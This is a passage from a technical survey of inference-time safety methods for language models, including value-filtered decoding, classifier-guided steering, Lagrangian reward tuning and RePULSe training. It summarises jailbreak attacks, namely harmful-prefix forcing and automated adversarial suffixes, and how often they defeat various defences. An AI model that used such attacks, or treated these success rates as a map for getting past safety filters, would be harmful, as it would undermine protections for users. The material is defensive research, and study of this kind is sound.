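A sampler needs a score for partial texts to steer them before they are complete. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) estimates V(s), the probability that the base model will finish the prefix s safely. This is the optimal twist when φ is 1 for a safe text and 0 for an unsafe one. The method draws tokens from the base model and takes the first one that keeps V at or above a threshold c. This is masking without the correcting weights, so the output does not follow σ. The goal is to change the base model's answers as little as possible.

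Such a filter will sometimes cut off harmless text. An answer that warns against mixing two household chemicals has to name them first, and at that point it may look like a recipe. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens. Let P be the probability that the base model answers the prompt safely. Among answers that turn out to be safe, the share that ever falls below the threshold is at most

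[c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − P)/P]

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, as the text grows. The average of these odds over answers that end safely never rises above their starting value, (1 − P)/P. By Ville's inequality, the odds among these answers therefore have at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times their starting value.

With c = 0.5, the bound is 1% for a prompt that the base model answers safely 99% of the time, and 11% for one that it answers safely 90% of the time. On the jailbreak prompt, where P is 0.1, the bound is already 100% at c = 0.1. A filter on unfinished text can therefore keep most harmless answers on ordinary prompts, but on a strong jailbreak this bound doesn't guarantee that it keeps any.

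The bound requires the exact V and may not hold with a trained estimate. The method therefore sets c using known safe answers, to keep the rate of needless interventions below a chosen level. The table compares the method with controlled decoding, which used the same estimated V, by the share of harmless responses on three safety datasets.

| Dataset | Base model | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Allowed rate of needless interventions |
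|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The other columns should be read alongside the last one, because Einbinder and colleagues report that the actual rate closely follows the allowed rate. These gains therefore came with changes to roughly half or more of the answers that were already safe. They ran controlled decoding at the weakest of the five strengths in their experiments. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model also supplied the training labels for V and judged the final responses, so the figures partly measure agreement with that model.

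When all candidate tokens fail the threshold, the method picks the one with the highest score. This avoids a refusal, but the output then includes text that the filter rejected.

The opposite mistake is to react too late, as the delayed twist does by scoring a token only after the next one. If the system displays text as it writes, a harmful instruction may already be on the user's screen by then. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives evidence that an earlier warning is possible. Its probe computes a score from the internal state of the model Ling-3.0-flash. At prefixes that annotators had marked as safe, this score predicted how often the continuations would be unsafe, so the probe was not just reacting to harmful words. The report then used the score to prune risky branches.

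*C-SafeGen* (2026) checks the text at the end of each claim instead of at every token, and can resample a claim that its guard model rejects. A finished claim is easier to judge than half a sentence. But resampling works only if the system has not yet shown the claim to the user.

### Steering or plain rejection

Steering can use less compute than rejection sampling, because a good twist function lets the sampler stop early on most of the texts that rejection sampling would write to the end. It can also help users with legitimate requests who would otherwise get a refusal, since a small change of direction is sometimes enough for the model to answer safely.

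Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, show how much steering can add to filtering. Their method, SConE, drafts a quick continuation for each likely next token. It then uses the gradient of a toxicity classifier to estimate how similar continuations would score, and favours tokens with good prospects. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 400 prompts, they wrote ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation:

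| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 37.25% | 64.5% | 12.2 |
| Best-of-N | 2.75% | 4.5% | 15.5 |
| SConE | 0.25% | 0% | 14.9 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, and lower is better. Steering improved on best-of-N without making the text less fluent, but best-of-N had already removed more than nine tenths of the problem. Because the same classifier guided both methods and graded the results, the experiment shows that steering produces texts that pass the filter but can't show how many of them are false acceptances.

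The first argument against steering is that scoring continuations takes a lot of compute. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by forcing its answer to begin with ten tokens of a harmful response. To defend the model, they used a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard to select continuations. With about 90 trillion floating-point operations per answer, the attack still succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

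Best-of-N calls the classifier once per finished text, while the other two methods call it for every branch they consider. Increasing beam search from two branches per step to four lowered the attack's success rate from 78% to 56% but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. The test used a tenth of a benchmark and limited responses to 32 tokens, so the exact rates are uncertain.

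Qiu and colleagues then trained a classifier that scores every possible next token in one pass, much like the twist networks that Zhao and colleagues use. Beam search with this classifier clearly outperformed best-of-N. The disadvantage of stepwise search therefore came largely from how the earlier classifier worked, and a sampler whose twist function takes little compute might avoid it.

#### Lagrangian reward augmentation

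A comparison from 2026 also favours whole texts. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, replace the yes-or-no filter with a learned cost c(x) for harmfulness and combine it with the reward:

r(x) − λc(x)

The penalty λ controls how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Developers often set it by hand, but Chittepu and colleagues compute it from a limit τ on the average cost. Their target distribution is the base model exponentially tilted by this combined score, and its average cost never rises as λ increases. A binary search on sample responses to a small set of prompts therefore finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. They then use that λ for all later prompts, without retraining the language model.

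They tested it on 1,024 prompts with 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. For the Llama model, λ was 0.6. Best-of-N with this score gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods. Three methods that apply the score to each token did worse. Graded by reward and cost models, all three were less helpful than the unsteered model. Controlled decoding was the strongest of the three. Another uses a reward model for whole responses to score partial ones. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model with the same kind of reward and cost, had the best balance overall.

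The choice of judge affected the result. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the best-of-N scores barely changed with λ. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so it seems to have graded general quality. Chittepu and colleagues consider the reward and cost models the better measure, but those models are the same kind of proxy that the method optimises.

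The link between λ and the cost limit holds for the distribution over whole texts. Token-by-token decoders don't sample from that distribution, so for them λ is a reasonable setting but is no longer tied to the limit. SMC targets that distribution, with φ(x) = exp(β(r(x) − λc(x))), so in principle it could use the calibrated λ and keep the link. But the limit applies to the average cost over many prompts, and a low average can include a few very harmful answers.

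#### No direct test of particle methods

No published experiment appears to have tested SMC, or any other particle method, as a safety filter on harmful requests. Einbinder and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Chittepu and colleagues all leave SMC out of their experiments. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) compares its method with best-of-N, beam search and two other steering methods, but not with SMC. Ahmed and colleagues list SMC's weaknesses, including lost diversity and dependence on the proposal, but do not run it.

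The nearest thing to a test is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which used a toxicity classifier to find toxic stories. It shows that a particle method can find texts with the safety classifier score it targets, even when such texts are very rare. Finding harmless stories would have been trivial with that model, because nearly all of its stories are harmless. A jailbreak makes safe texts rare, and the best available evidence for that case comes from beam search and token-level steering. Those results are mixed, and neither method corrects its output with weights.

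### Sampling bad outputs in order to train them away

The toxic-story experiment suggests that these samplers could also find a model's rare bad outputs during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, published in 2025, does this with a method called RePULSe. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to write it. As training succeeds, the model writes bad outputs less often, so progress on the remaining failures slows. A failure with probability one in a million still occurs about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

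RePULSe gives the sampler a target that favours low rewards,

σ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−βr(x))

where p is the current version of the model in training. The target therefore changes as the model improves, and keeps pointing at the bad outputs that are still fairly likely. A second language model, the proposal q, learns to write them. Each training step then does the following:

1. Draw texts from p and apply ordinary reinforcement learning to raise the expected reward.
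2. Draw texts from q and give them importance weights for the target σ.
3. Lower p's probability of the texts from step 2, in proportion to their weights.
4. Train q to match the new target more closely.

The proposal learns by a modified form of contrastive twist learning. The researchers wanted it to cover the whole target, because a proposal that found only one kind of bad output would leave the others in place. They also tried a target that includes only texts with a reward below a threshold. This target worked less well in limited tests, possibly because the proposal has nothing to learn from when no sample's reward falls below the threshold.

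In a first experiment, a small GPT-2 model continued "This man is a" with two tokens. That is short enough to compute the exact probability that the output contains a word from a list of mostly swear words. With standard reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With RePULSe, it continued to fall and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward.

Two larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial:

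| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| An output counts as bad below | −5 | −7 |

RePULSe needs samples from both p and q, which roughly doubles the computation per step. To keep the comparison fair, every method got the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many model updates. It still reached a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of a bad output in the larger setting. In the smaller setting, its trade-off was better where bad outputs were already rare.

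Training with RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. An automated method found a ten-token suffix for each of ten prompts, and an attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 responses was bad. Fewer attacks succeeded against the RePULSe models, though ten prompts are a small sample.

RePULSe's advantage depended on training the model until its progress had nearly leveled off. Training takes longer to level off when the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker. In that setting, RePULSe after two passes through the prompts was far behind standard methods after four. RePULSe could also work poorly on a model that starts out with very few bad outputs, because the proposal would have little to learn from.

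Sampling errors do less immediate harm in this setting than in a filter, because no user sees the samples. A weight that is too large or a duplicated text makes one training step less efficient. Coverage still matters, because training won't remove a kind of bad output that the proposal never generates. False acceptances also matter, because if the reward model gives a harmful text a high reward, RePULSe will not target that text, and the ordinary reinforcement learning in the same step may make it more likely. The same reward model also counted the bad outputs at the end.

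The proposal is also a risk because it is a model trained to produce harmful text. The researchers consider the danger limited for models this small, but warn that a capable proposal could do serious damage if someone released or stole it.
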